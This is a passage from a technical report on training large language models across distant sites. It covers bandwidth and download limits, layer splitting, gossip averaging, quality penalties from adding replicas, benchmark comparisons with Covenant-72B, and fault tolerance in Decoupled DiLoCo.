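Covenant-72B used H = 30, so its 140,000 or so steps made about 4,670 rounds. At 896 bits per block of 4,096 parameters, each replica's message comes to

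72 billion × 896 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 15.8 billion bits, or about 2 GB.

Uploading that at 100 Mbps takes 158 seconds. The table shows how much each change contributes. As before, it counts sending each update once.

| What each replica sends | Size of one message | Upload time at 100 Mbps over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients every step | 144 GB | 51 years |
| 16-bit pseudo-gradients every 30 steps | 144 GB | 1.7 years |
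| 4-bit pseudo-gradients every 30 steps | 36 GB | 156 days |
| SparseLoCo messages every 30 steps | 2 GB | 8.5 days |

Computing takes about 65 days, so 8.5 days of uploading is quite manageable.

The 4-bit version could also keep up if it synchronised less often. Uploading its 36 GB takes 48 minutes, about as long as 72 training steps, so replicas that kept training during the exchange would need at least 72 steps between synchronisations (H ≥ 72). If 20 replicas average in a ring, each sends 1.9 times as much data, and the minimum H rises to about 137.

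### Why downloads become the limit

Each replica also has to receive the messages from all the others. With 20 replicas, that is 19 messages of about 2 GB each, or about 37 GB per round. At 100 Mbps, the download would take 50 minutes, although the replicas only compute for 20 minutes per round. Over the whole run, downloading would take about 160 days.

Ordinary averaging avoids this problem because the sites add gradients together as they pass them along, so no site receives more than twice the size of one gradient. SparseLoCo messages are harder to combine because each replica picks different positions. Covenant-72B's peers therefore downloaded every message separately and did the averaging themselves.

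With SparseLoCo, each replica's download grows as more replicas join. With 100 replicas, each would download 195 GB per round, which takes 52 minutes even at 500 Mbps. Beyond about 37 replicas, each would download more than if they averaged complete 4-bit pseudo-gradients in a ring. Sarfi and colleagues suggest summing values wherever the positions overlap, which would slow the growth.

Uploads stayed at 2 GB only because Covenant-72B used a commercial storage service, Cloudflare R2. Each peer uploaded one copy of its message, and the service delivered it to everyone else. If peers had passed messages around a ring themselves, each would have uploaded about 37 GB as well. So the run relied on one company's servers for its traffic, even though its chips had many owners.

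The timings in the Covenant-72B paper do not seem to fit these sizes. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took an average of 70 seconds per round, with nodes staying below "500 Mb/s" for downloads and "110 Mb/s" for uploads. If "Mb" means megabits, the upload would take 143 seconds at those speeds and the download about 10 minutes. Lower participation does not explain the gap, because downloading from the average of 16.9 contributors would still take more than 8 minutes.

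"Mb/s" here most likely means megabytes per second. The upload would then take 18 seconds and the download 75, much closer to the reported total. This also fits an earlier 8-billion-parameter run, for which Sarfi and colleagues report 12 seconds of communication with 15 peers. If that run used the same compression, each peer downloaded about 3 GB, which takes 49 seconds at 500 megabits per second but 6 seconds at 500 megabytes per second.

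If so, Covenant-72B's peers needed about 4 Gbps for downloads and 0.9 Gbps for uploads. Data centres can easily buy that capacity, but few homes have it. With true speeds of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, each round would take about 32 minutes instead of 21, and the chips would compute only 62% of the time.

All these figures grow in proportion to model size. For a trillion parameters, each message would be 27 GB, and each of 20 replicas would download about 520 GB per round, which would take 17 minutes at 4 Gbps.

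### Splitting the layers across the internet

DiLoCo and its descendants all need a full replica of the model at each site. A replica of a trillion-parameter model would take up eight to twenty terabytes, so each site would need roughly 45 to 110 B200s, compared with eight for Covenant-72B. Much smaller machines can take part if they split the model by layers instead.

Ryabinin and colleagues designed SWARM for unreliable machines of this kind. It divides the model into stages of consecutive layers, and several machines hold copies of each stage. Each batch goes to whichever machine in the next stage is available, so training can continue when a machine drops out, and machines can move between stages to even out the load. With additional compression, they trained a model on cheap T4 GPUs connected at less than 200 Mbps. Because several layers shared parameters, the model stored one billion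 of them instead of about 13 billion.

The difficulty is the traffic between stages. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin considers a 7.5-billion-parameter model with a width of about 4,000. The activations for one 4,000-token sequence come to 67 MB, which takes about 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. Passing them through 32 layers on separate machines would take around three minutes for the forward pass alone. DiLoCo does not reduce this traffic, because it compresses parameter updates, not activations. Rounding the activations more coarsely doesn't work well either, because the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

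*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis, 2025) describes a way to send less data by changing the model itself. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. If every layer can only add changes along the same small set of directions, their sum also lies along those directions, so a machine can describe it with far fewer numbers.

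Suppose the list X has d numbers per token and the layers share k directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. The token's starting values, E, do not fit into the k directions, but every machine can look up their fixed part in its own copy of a table. The sender subtracts E and transmits

**C = (X − E)U**

which has k numbers instead of d. The receiver recovers the original exactly:

**X = CUᵀ + E**

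The same method works for the gradients on the way back. Ramasinghe and colleagues call the compression lossless, and no information is lost in transmission, but the model has less freedom than an ordinary one because its layers can write only to k directions (which may shift slowly during training). They argue that this restriction does little harm, since the relevant matrices in ordinary models drift towards a small set of directions anyway. In their tests, the restricted models learned about as well over 80 Mbps links as ordinary models did over 100 Gbps. With hundredfold compression, Snewin's 5-second transfer takes 0.05 seconds.

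Pluralis calls this approach Protocol Learning and the resulting networks Protocol Models. No contributor ever holds the complete model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends the idea to training and using a model collaboratively without anyone assembling its full weights. This could let contributors share ownership and charge for access, which open-weight projects cannot easily do.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The model had seven stages, and 330 contributor nodes took part, mostly with consumer GPUs. By the usual formula, training took about 2.6e22 FLOP, roughly a nineteenth of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Per unit of computing power, the pool processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised H100 run.

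Machines holding the same stage still have to keep their parameters in agreement. Every 20 steps, they average a different 5% of the stage's parameters in the background, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a contributor needs about 113 Mbps in total. Their figures imply that activations use only 40 Mbps of this and averaging uses the rest. In tests, averaging failed more often at 100 Mbps than at 200, so a realistic minimum is probably closer to 200 Mbps. A typical home connection, which uploads at about 60 Mbps, is too slow.

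Pluralis also ran the most sensitive parts of the system itself. Contributors could run only the middle stages, while the first and last ran on cloud machines with fast connections. Only Pluralis's machines did the averaging, so that a contributor who left halfway through could not spoil a round. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised in this respect.

Suppose a chain of machines trains the 72-billion-parameter model, processing the same 393,000 tokens per step as one Covenant-72B peer. With 16-bit activations and hundredfold compression, each boundary between machines carries about 64 MB in each direction. A machine in the middle of the chain sends activations one way and gradients the other, so it uploads about 130 MB per step, or 4 GB over 30 steps, and downloads at least as much. For comparison, a SparseLoCo peer uploads 2 GB and downloads 37 GB. The chain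 needs extra traffic for averaging within each stage, but its links could be much slower.

The drawback is that a large model needs a long chain of machines. Training a 72-billion-parameter model takes roughly 600 to 1,400 GB of memory, or 24 to 60 consumer GPUs with 24 GB each. In Pluralis's system, every batch returns to a coordinating machine between stages, so each added stage adds a round trip. The system hides these delays by keeping many batches in progress at once. Even so, latency and the type of GPU limited the speed of Pluralis-8B, and bandwidth above the minimum made no difference.

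Avraham and colleagues expect larger models to be easier, for the same reason as the square-cube law. They also found that the number of directions needed grew more slowly than the width, from 40 at a width of 2,048 to 51 at 5,120, but they do not claim a general rule from two models. As with Long's deeper models, the limited memory of each machine would reduce the gain.

### Averaging with only some of the other sites

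In DiLoCo, as in ordinary training, one slow replica can hold up all the others, and a single failed connection can force them all to restart the exchange. In gossip averaging, each replica averages with one or a few partners at a time, and information spreads through the group over several rounds.

The simplest version pairs replicas at random. With M replicas, one exchange reduces the expected disagreement between them (measured as squared distance from the overall average) to

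**(M − 2) ÷ 2(M − 1)**

of what it was. That is 43% for 8 replicas and 47% for 20. The replicas never agree completely, since each starts to drift again as soon as it resumes training. But a failed exchange affects only one pair, and the group catches up later.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a Pluralis paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines gossip with DiLoCo by splitting each synchronisation into two exchanges. The first averages the parameters from the end of the previous round in the background, while the replicas train for their next H steps. The second averages the new pseudo-gradients at the end of those steps, and the replicas have to wait for it. Each replica then applies its averaged pseudo-gradient to the averaged parameters. Either exchange can involve all the replicas or just pairs, and the second is optional.

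They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 100, and simulated how busy the chips would be on different links.

| Background exchange | Exchange that replicas wait for | Time computing at 100 Mbps | At 200 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone (ordinary DiLoCo) | 36% | 53% |
| Pairs | Pairs | 49% | 66% |
| Everyone | Pairs | 36% | 66% |
| Everyone | None | 56% | 100% |

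In the fastest option, each replica averages with all the others in the background, rather than in pairs. It continues from its own parameters without waiting for the result, so the replicas are never fully synchronised. Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that at 200 Mbps this method would process a trillion tokens in 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo. It caused a small loss in quality. Adding a pairwise exchange at the end of each round kept the replicas closer together and recovered most of that loss, but at 100 Mbps it cancelled out the gain in speed.

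Gossip's pairwise exchanges at most halve the traffic of averaging with everyone in a ring, so most of the benefit comes from less waiting and fewer restarts. Decoupled DiLoCo, a later variant, also aims to keep a run going when some replicas are slow or fail. Koneputugodage and colleagues sent uncompressed values, which would be unworkable for a 72-billion-parameter model at these speeds.

A combination with SparseLoCo looks more promising on paper. If each replica downloaded one partner's message instead of 19, its download would fall from 37 GB to 2 GB per round. But the replicas would no longer hold identical parameters, which SparseLoCo currently assumes. Research on combining the two ideas continues. *SPICE* (2026), for example, proposes sparse parameter gossip for training language models.

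### Matching a method to a run

The first constraint is usually memory. A site that can hold a full replica can use any of these methods, and the choice then depends on its links and the number of partners. Large data centres with their own fibre have little reason to accept SparseLoCo's heavier compression, because Streaming DiLoCo reduces the traffic to well below the bandwidth they can buy. SparseLoCo suits a couple of dozen smaller data centres on ordinary commercial connections. Owners of single GPUs can contribute to a large model only by splitting its layers among their machines.

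The figures below show where each method has worked or should work. They are not a ranking, because they come from models of very different sizes.

| Method | Link at each site | Memory at each site | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients every step | Around 29 Gbps for eight B200s; terabits per second for 100,000 chips | Full replica | A few, on dedicated fibre |
| DiLoCo | About 300 Mbps for 10 billion parameters | Full replica, plus two more copies of the parameters | Up to 14 in INTELLECT-1 |
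| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 to 5 Gbps for 1 to 100 billion parameters, in simulation | Full replica; most of the extra copies can stay off the chips | Two in the main tests; best for a few large sites |
| SparseLoCo | About 0.9 Gbps up and 4 Gbps down for 72 billion parameters and 20 sites | Full replica: eight B200s for 72 billion parameters | About 20; every extra site adds to the downloads |
| Layers split, with compressed activations | About 200 Mbps for 8.6 billion parameters, with low latency | A few layers, which fit on one consumer GPU | Hundreds, with some reliable machines at the core |
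| Background averaging or gossip | 100 to 200 Mbps for 1.5 billion parameters | Full replica | 8 to 16 in tests; best where links often fail |

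## Checking how much model quality is lost

Methods such as DiLoCo reduce how much data crosses the network, but they also change what a model learns. Replicas that train alone for 30 or 100 steps end up with different parameters than ordinary training would have produced. If the resulting model is worse, the developer needs extra compute to make up the difference, and so spends more on chips to save on networking.

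### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair test compares the loss of two models on text that was not in their training data. Both models are the same size and are trained on the same number of tokens from the same dataset, so they use the same training compute. One is trained the ordinary way and the other with the distributed method.

Both methods also need equally careful tuning, which is easier to get wrong. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, a Google study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow, searched for the best learning rate and batch size separately for each method. Ordinary training did best with fairly small batches and got worse quickly as they grew. DiLoCo tolerated larger batches, and with large enough ones even eight replicas beat ordinary training. A test that gives both methods the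 same large batch can therefore make DiLoCo look better than it is. (Tolerating large batches is still a real advantage, because it lets more chips work at once.)

Tuning can matter more than the training method. At 10 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues used two formulas to predict settings for DiLoCo with one replica. The settings from one formula gave a loss of 2.086, slightly better than the 2.090 from ordinary training, while those from the other gave a worse loss of 2.103.

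Equal compute here means equal FLOP, not equal time, so the time spent waiting on slow links is in addition to any loss in quality.

### Converting lost quality into compute

Researchers report quality as loss, as perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) or as bits per byte, which is loss rescaled to the length of the text. The same gap in quality gives different percentages in perplexity and in loss. In the original DiLoCo experiment, the perplexities of 15.02 and 15.30 differ by 1.8%, but the losses differ by 0.7%.

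Even a small gap in loss is expensive, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. For ordinary training, Charles and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with N². Doubling the compute therefore lowered the loss by only about 3%. Turning the relationship round gives a rule for the compute needed to close a gap:

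**compute multiplier ≈ (loss with distributed training ÷ loss with ordinary training)²¹**

By this rule, a loss 1% higher costs 23% more compute, and a loss 2% higher costs 52% more.

The exponent depends on the curve. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) makes the same kind of conversion for models trained too many times on some of their data. It equates a 2 to 4% rise in loss with wasting 19 to 33% of the compute, while the rule above would give 34 to 56%. Its curve levels off at a minimum loss, however much compute is used, and is based on only six data points. A curve from the same experiments as the gap is the best choice, but even then the result is a rough estimate.

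### How the gap changes with size and replicas

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with full tuning at each size. They compared ordinary training with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas, with synchronisation every 30 steps. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters on up to four replicas, using settings predicted from the smaller runs.

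The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary training. The last column applies the rule above to the eight-replica results.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute multiplier at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 |
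| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | – |

More replicas made the model worse at almost every size. Larger models lost less quality, up to 2.4 billion parameters. Beyond that, the gap in loss with four replicas stopped shrinking. It was 0.26% at 2.4 billion, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4-billion model, but its losses, 2.230 and 2.224, give 0.27%.) The two largest models were not fully tuned, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. But these results don't support forecasting that the gap will disappear at frontier scale.

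Charles and colleagues also varied the number of steps between synchronisations, up to 300. Loss rose slightly as the interval grew, but less in larger models, which suggests that large models can synchronise less often. Koneputugodage and colleagues tested longer intervals and found the opposite. Increasing the interval from 100 steps to 1,000 made little difference to a 160-million-parameter model but made models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters noticeably worse. Both findings could hold, since the intervals differ, but a developer shouldn't assume that a much longer interval will work for a larger model.

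### Why the same results look like a win and a 1.5-fold penalty

Charles and colleagues write in their summary that DiLoCo, when well tuned, scales better with model size than ordinary training and can beat it even on small models. But Epoch AI concluded from the same results that going from one replica to eight is like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

The two statements describe different runs. One-replica DiLoCo beat ordinary training, and two-replica DiLoCo did too once the model was large enough. The one-replica result has little to do with slow networks, because a single replica has no other site to exchange data with. It shows that DiLoCo's outer momentum improves the optimiser. Epoch AI's figure compares eight replicas with one-replica DiLoCo, which is a slightly tougher standard than ordinary training.

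Epoch AI gives no derivation for the 1.5, but a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs leads to a similar number. With M replicas,

**loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116**

Using eight replicas instead of one multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, an increase of 2.4%. Offsetting this requires a model 1.28 times larger, which takes 1.28², or about 1.6, times the compute. But the formula gives the same percentage increase at every model size, and the measured gap was smaller for large models. Based only on the losses at 2.4 billion parameters, matching the loss of one replica with eight takes 1.34 times the compute. Matching ordinary training, which a developer would otherwise use, takes 1.25 times the compute.

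### Extrapolating to 10,000 replicas

Epoch AI then estimated that, "naively", a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as centralised training. The figure follows if every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute by 1.5. Since 10,000 is 8 to the power of 4.43, the total penalty is

**1.5^4.43 ≈ 6**

The answer depends heavily on the starting value. The same calculation gives 3.7 when it starts from 1.34, the figure measured at 2.4 billion parameters, and 8.8 when it starts from the fitted formula's value.

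It also assumes that every doubling of the replicas has the same effect on loss, but in the 2.4-billion-parameter runs the effect grew. Going from one replica to two added 0.006 to the loss, two to four added 0.009, and four to eight added 0.019. If that pattern continued, the penalty at 10,000 replicas would be far above six. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for how size and replicas affect loss, and the simple power law predicted results held back from the fit least accurately. They left the choice of a better formula open.

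Adding replicas does harm partly because each one gets a smaller share of the batch. Even a batch of 63 million tokens, the size in Epoch AI's example of training over home connections, leaves each of 10,000 replicas only 6,300 tokens per step, or about three sequences of the length used for Covenant-72B. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can cause errors from the first step, before the replicas have drifted apart. AdamW rescales each gradient value by an estimate of its usual size, and rescaling before averaging gives a different result from rescaling afterwards.

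Suppose, as an extreme case, that an optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient, and two replicas compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same parameter. Ordinary training averages the gradients to 1 and takes a full step. If each replica takes its own step first, the two steps cancel out and the parameter doesn't move.

Better optimisers can reduce the degradation. Belilovsky and colleagues tested several with 8 to 96 replicas. At 96, the best showed up to 6% less degradation than existing methods, measured relative to ordinary training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes IsoLoCo, which keeps AdamW but changes how replicas combine their pseudo-gradients, evening out the size of the update in different directions. With 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, its loss was about 5.8% lower than DiLoCo's. With eight replicas of a billion-parameter model,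 the improvement was 1.2%, nearly as large as the penalty for using eight replicas in the 1.3-billion-parameter runs by Charles and colleagues. Epoch AI's estimate may therefore be too pessimistic about future methods, even if it is too optimistic about plain DiLoCo.

The penalty also depends on who is training. A replica can span a whole data centre, so a company with ten large sites needs only ten replicas, and its penalty would be about 1.6 under Epoch AI's rule. An open network that gathers the same number of chips from thousands of small contributors, each with its own replica, would face a penalty several times larger. Grouping the contributors into fewer replicas would reduce the penalty, but would require either faster links within each group or splitting the model by layers.

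### Covenant-72B beside centrally trained models

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, is the largest model trained this way over the internet for which developers have published detailed results. At least 70 peers, each with eight or more B200 chips, took part at some point in the run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round. The model was trained on about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text from DCLM, a public dataset, and then on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics.

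Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models of similar size trained in single clusters, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and with two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and the Psyche network's 40-billion-parameter Consilience. They ran all the models through the same evaluation. The scores are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt, and the compute figures come from the usual formula.

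| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6e22 | 2.9e23 | 4.8e23 | 5.5e23 | 8.4e23 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
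| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

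Covenant-72B's average is about the same as K2's and slightly below that of LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained with nearly twice as much compute. It is far above the averages of earlier models trained over the internet. Consilience did badly for its compute. It scored 24.2 on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options. It was trained with a different method, which sends compressed updates at every step, and Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first run of a project that was still under way.

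The chat version of Covenant-72B, which was trained further on conversations and instructions, again had mixed results. It beat the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B at following precise instructions (64.7%, against 45.5% and 40.7%) and on competition mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, it scored 63.9%, well behind K2's 79.0%. This further training used fewer than 15 billion tokens and took place outside the network, so the chat scores are weaker evidence about training over the internet.

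In each of these comparisons, the models were trained on different data. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at filtering web text, so a newer dataset could make up for a less efficient training method. The instructions and code that Covenant-72B was trained on at the end of its main training could also have helped it on exam questions. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. They attribute their model's lower scores on some tests mainly to differences in data and training recipes, and the same differences could explain its higher scores on others.

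The scores therefore can't rule out a substantial penalty. Extending Epoch AI's rule to 20 replicas gives a penalty factor of about 1.8. With that penalty, Covenant-72B would have learned as much as an ordinary run with 2.7e23 FLOP, half of what K2 used. Better data might have closed a gap of that size. But the penalty may have been smaller, because Epoch AI's rule is for DiLoCo, and SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo in small tests by its developers. Lidin and colleagues also say that small experiments on identical data showed improvements over ordinary AdamW on MMLU and the two ARC tests.

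Training the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same tokens in one cluster would show directly how much quality is lost. That would take roughly 260,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.6 million at Macrocosmos's estimate of $50 an hour for eight B200s. The cost is probably why controlled comparisons stop at much smaller models.

### Two sites, 9,000 miles apart

A more recent result suggests no penalty, at least with two sites. According to a summary on the news aggregator Digg in November 2026, the company Core Automation trained a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25 Gbps link. The model reportedly finished with about 1% lower bits per byte than with standard training, meaning it predicted text slightly better.

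The networking claims are easy to believe. A full set of 16-bit pseudo-gradients for 32 billion parameters is 64 GB, which takes about 20 seconds to send at 25 Gbps. Light takes about 70 milliseconds to cover the distance in fibre, which is negligible compared with the transfer time.

The quality result is more surprising, because Charles and colleagues found a small advantage from training with two replicas. The largest was about 0.3%, at 10 billion parameters and with the better of their two sets of predicted settings. An advantage of 1% would be worth about a fifth of the compute. But any advantage may come partly from a better optimiser or more careful tuning rather than from how the sites synchronised. If so, a single cluster could adopt the same improvements and the advantage would disappear. The result would still suggest that one company can join two distant sites with little or no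 loss of quality. It would be much weaker evidence about 20 sites, because quality fell in other experiments as the number of replicas grew.

OpenDiLoCo, Prime Intellect's 2024 replication of DiLoCo with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, reached a more cautious conclusion. Adding replicas gave a better model after the same number of steps, but the improvement was modest for the extra compute used. This is compatible with Core Automation's result, because the caution is about adding replicas and Core Automation used only two sites.

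### Signs of a poor result

Most distributed runs have no matching ordinary run beside them, so an outsider has to look for indirect signs of trouble.

One sign of lost quality is a loss curve that flattens too early. Covenant-72B's loss and several other measures began to level off after about 110,000 of its 140,000 steps. Lidin and colleagues lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. Improvement eventually slows in all training, so a flat curve is weak evidence of a problem without a forecast of where the loss should be. Developers can make that forecast by training a series of smaller models in the ordinary way on the same data.

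Replicas can also drift apart. Koneputugodage and colleagues measured how much the replicas' predictions differed, on a scale where zero means identical predictions. In a version of DiLoCo that averages in the background and never fully synchronises, the largest difference rose from 0.34 with 100 steps between exchanges to 0.49 with 1,000. Perplexity stayed close to that of ordinary DiLoCo with the same interval, so drift alone doesn't prove that the model is bad. But developers can measure it during the run as an early warning.

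A small model trained on a great deal of data is a subtler sign of lost quality. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, or 100 per parameter. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 22 billion parameters on 450 billion tokens. A network whose machines have too little memory for the larger model may have to train the smaller one on more data, which yields less quality for the same compute. Epoch AI considered INTELLECT-1's loss of performance modest because its scores were similar to those of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with similar training compute. But INTELLECT-1 has more than six times as many parameters, so it costs far more to run.

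Developers often choose to train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to use afterwards. Longer training does not seem to put DiLoCo at a further disadvantage. Charles and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times the usual number of tokens, with up to four replicas, and the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training barely changed.

### The largest scale at which parity has been shown

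Distributed training has matched ordinary training for models of up to about 10 billion parameters, counting only comparisons that used equal model sizes and token counts and published their details. Charles and colleagues matched ordinary training at that size with two replicas and 200 billion tokens, but fell 0.3% short with four replicas. With eight replicas, the largest model to match ordinary training on benchmarks is the 9-billion-parameter model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

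The 10-billion-parameter run took about 1.2e22 FLOP. Covenant-72B used 40 times as much, and Grok 4 used about 40,000 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. Core Automation's model would raise the record to 32 billion parameters, but only some of them are active for each token, so its lead in compute may be much smaller than its lead in parameters.

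## Keeping a run going when machines fail, differ or cannot be trusted

The estimates so far mostly assume that every machine works throughout the run. But large runs lose chips, memory and network links all the time, and in an open network contributors can also leave without warning or cheat.

### Why one failed chip can stop a run

In ordinary training, chips need each other's results before they can start the next step. If one fails, the others wait, and usually the whole job restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimiser. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a small-scale example, a run on 480 GPUs that had hardware problems almost every week. The developers kept four spare servers, swapped one in after each failure and relaunched the job.

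Adding chips makes failures more frequent:

**time between failures in the cluster ≈ time between failures per chip ÷ number of chips**

Even if each chip fails only once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds.

Real chips seem to do better than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 of Meta's GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta. The last column below applies the formula in reverse, and the 32,000-GPU row assumes eight GPUs per server.

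| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Implied time per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 480 | About a week | 9 years |
| Llama 3 | 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 5.6 years |
| Later Meta job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 years |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 years |

The formula is only a rough guide. Scaling up from the 32,000-GPU job would give a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the interval Meta estimated. Network parts also fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a link would fail in under half an hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

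Restarting also takes longer in a larger cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At the larger size, a full restart took up to 10 minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, the cluster trains for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time, compared with 95–97% for the 32,000-GPU job.

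Some faults don't stop the job. According to *MCCL*, slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and a slow component can hold back every chip that waits for it. Other faults silently corrupt the results. Meta traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

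Many failures are easy to repair, though. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of a 256-GPU system in which restarting the software on the same hardware fixed 73% of failures. At ByteDance, such restarts fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs.

### Restarting one replica instead of the whole run

One remedy is to restart only the replica that contains the failed chip. Meta's system does this while still exchanging gradients at every step. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas. When they shut one replica down, the other 11 paused and then continued without it.

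They calculate that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, assuming a failure every 18 minutes and a total stall of three minutes per failure. In the test, however, the run stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. Counting both stalls gives about 72%. Salpekar and colleagues later found ways to remove 90 seconds of the delay, which would bring the figure back to roughly 80%, but had not repeated the test.

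In DiLoCo too, one failed replica can hold up the rest. Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that skipping a failed synchronisation can make training unstable, because synchronisation removes the disagreement that builds up between replicas.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

In April 2026, Google published a version of DiLoCo in which no replica waits for another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes how it works:

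1. Each replica trains at its own pace on its own share of the data. After every step, it sends a short progress report to a central program, the synchroniser.
2. The synchroniser holds the shared parameters in 24 fragments and updates one fragment per step. It needs reports from only a minimum number of replicas, called the quorum. In most of Google's experiments, the quorum was one.
3. Once it has a quorum, the synchroniser waits a little longer so that slower replicas can take part. This is the grace window.
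4. It collects the fragment from every replica that has reported and averages their changes, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more tokens.
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends out the new fragment. Each replica overwrites its own version when the new one arrives.

The grace window adds no training time as long as the whole exchange finishes while the replicas are computing. Google allowed two steps for each exchange. If a step takes 5 seconds, the synchroniser has 10 seconds in total. If reaching a quorum takes 1 of those seconds and the exchange takes 4, the synchroniser can wait almost 5 more seconds for late replicas.

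The weight of each replica is

**weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)**

where both numbers count from the last time the replica received that fragment. Suppose one replica completes 24 steps of a million tokens each. Another has lost half its chips and completes 24 steps of half a million tokens. The first has processed twice as many tokens, with twice as many in each step, so its changes count four times as much.

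A replica that drops out briefly resumes with slightly outdated parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer absence, it copies the parameters and optimiser state from a healthy replica, which keeps training during the transfer. The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, which Google considers much more stable than AI chips.

Another difficulty is that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas partly cancel out when averaged, because they point in nearly unrelated directions. The average of M of them is only about 1/√M as long as each one. Google therefore averages their lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 replicas of a two-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

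Other researchers are changing the design. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) proposes an outer optimiser that accounts for how out of date each update is. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces the central synchroniser with exchanges among a few machines at a time, as in gossip averaging, and lets slower machines take fewer steps between exchanges.

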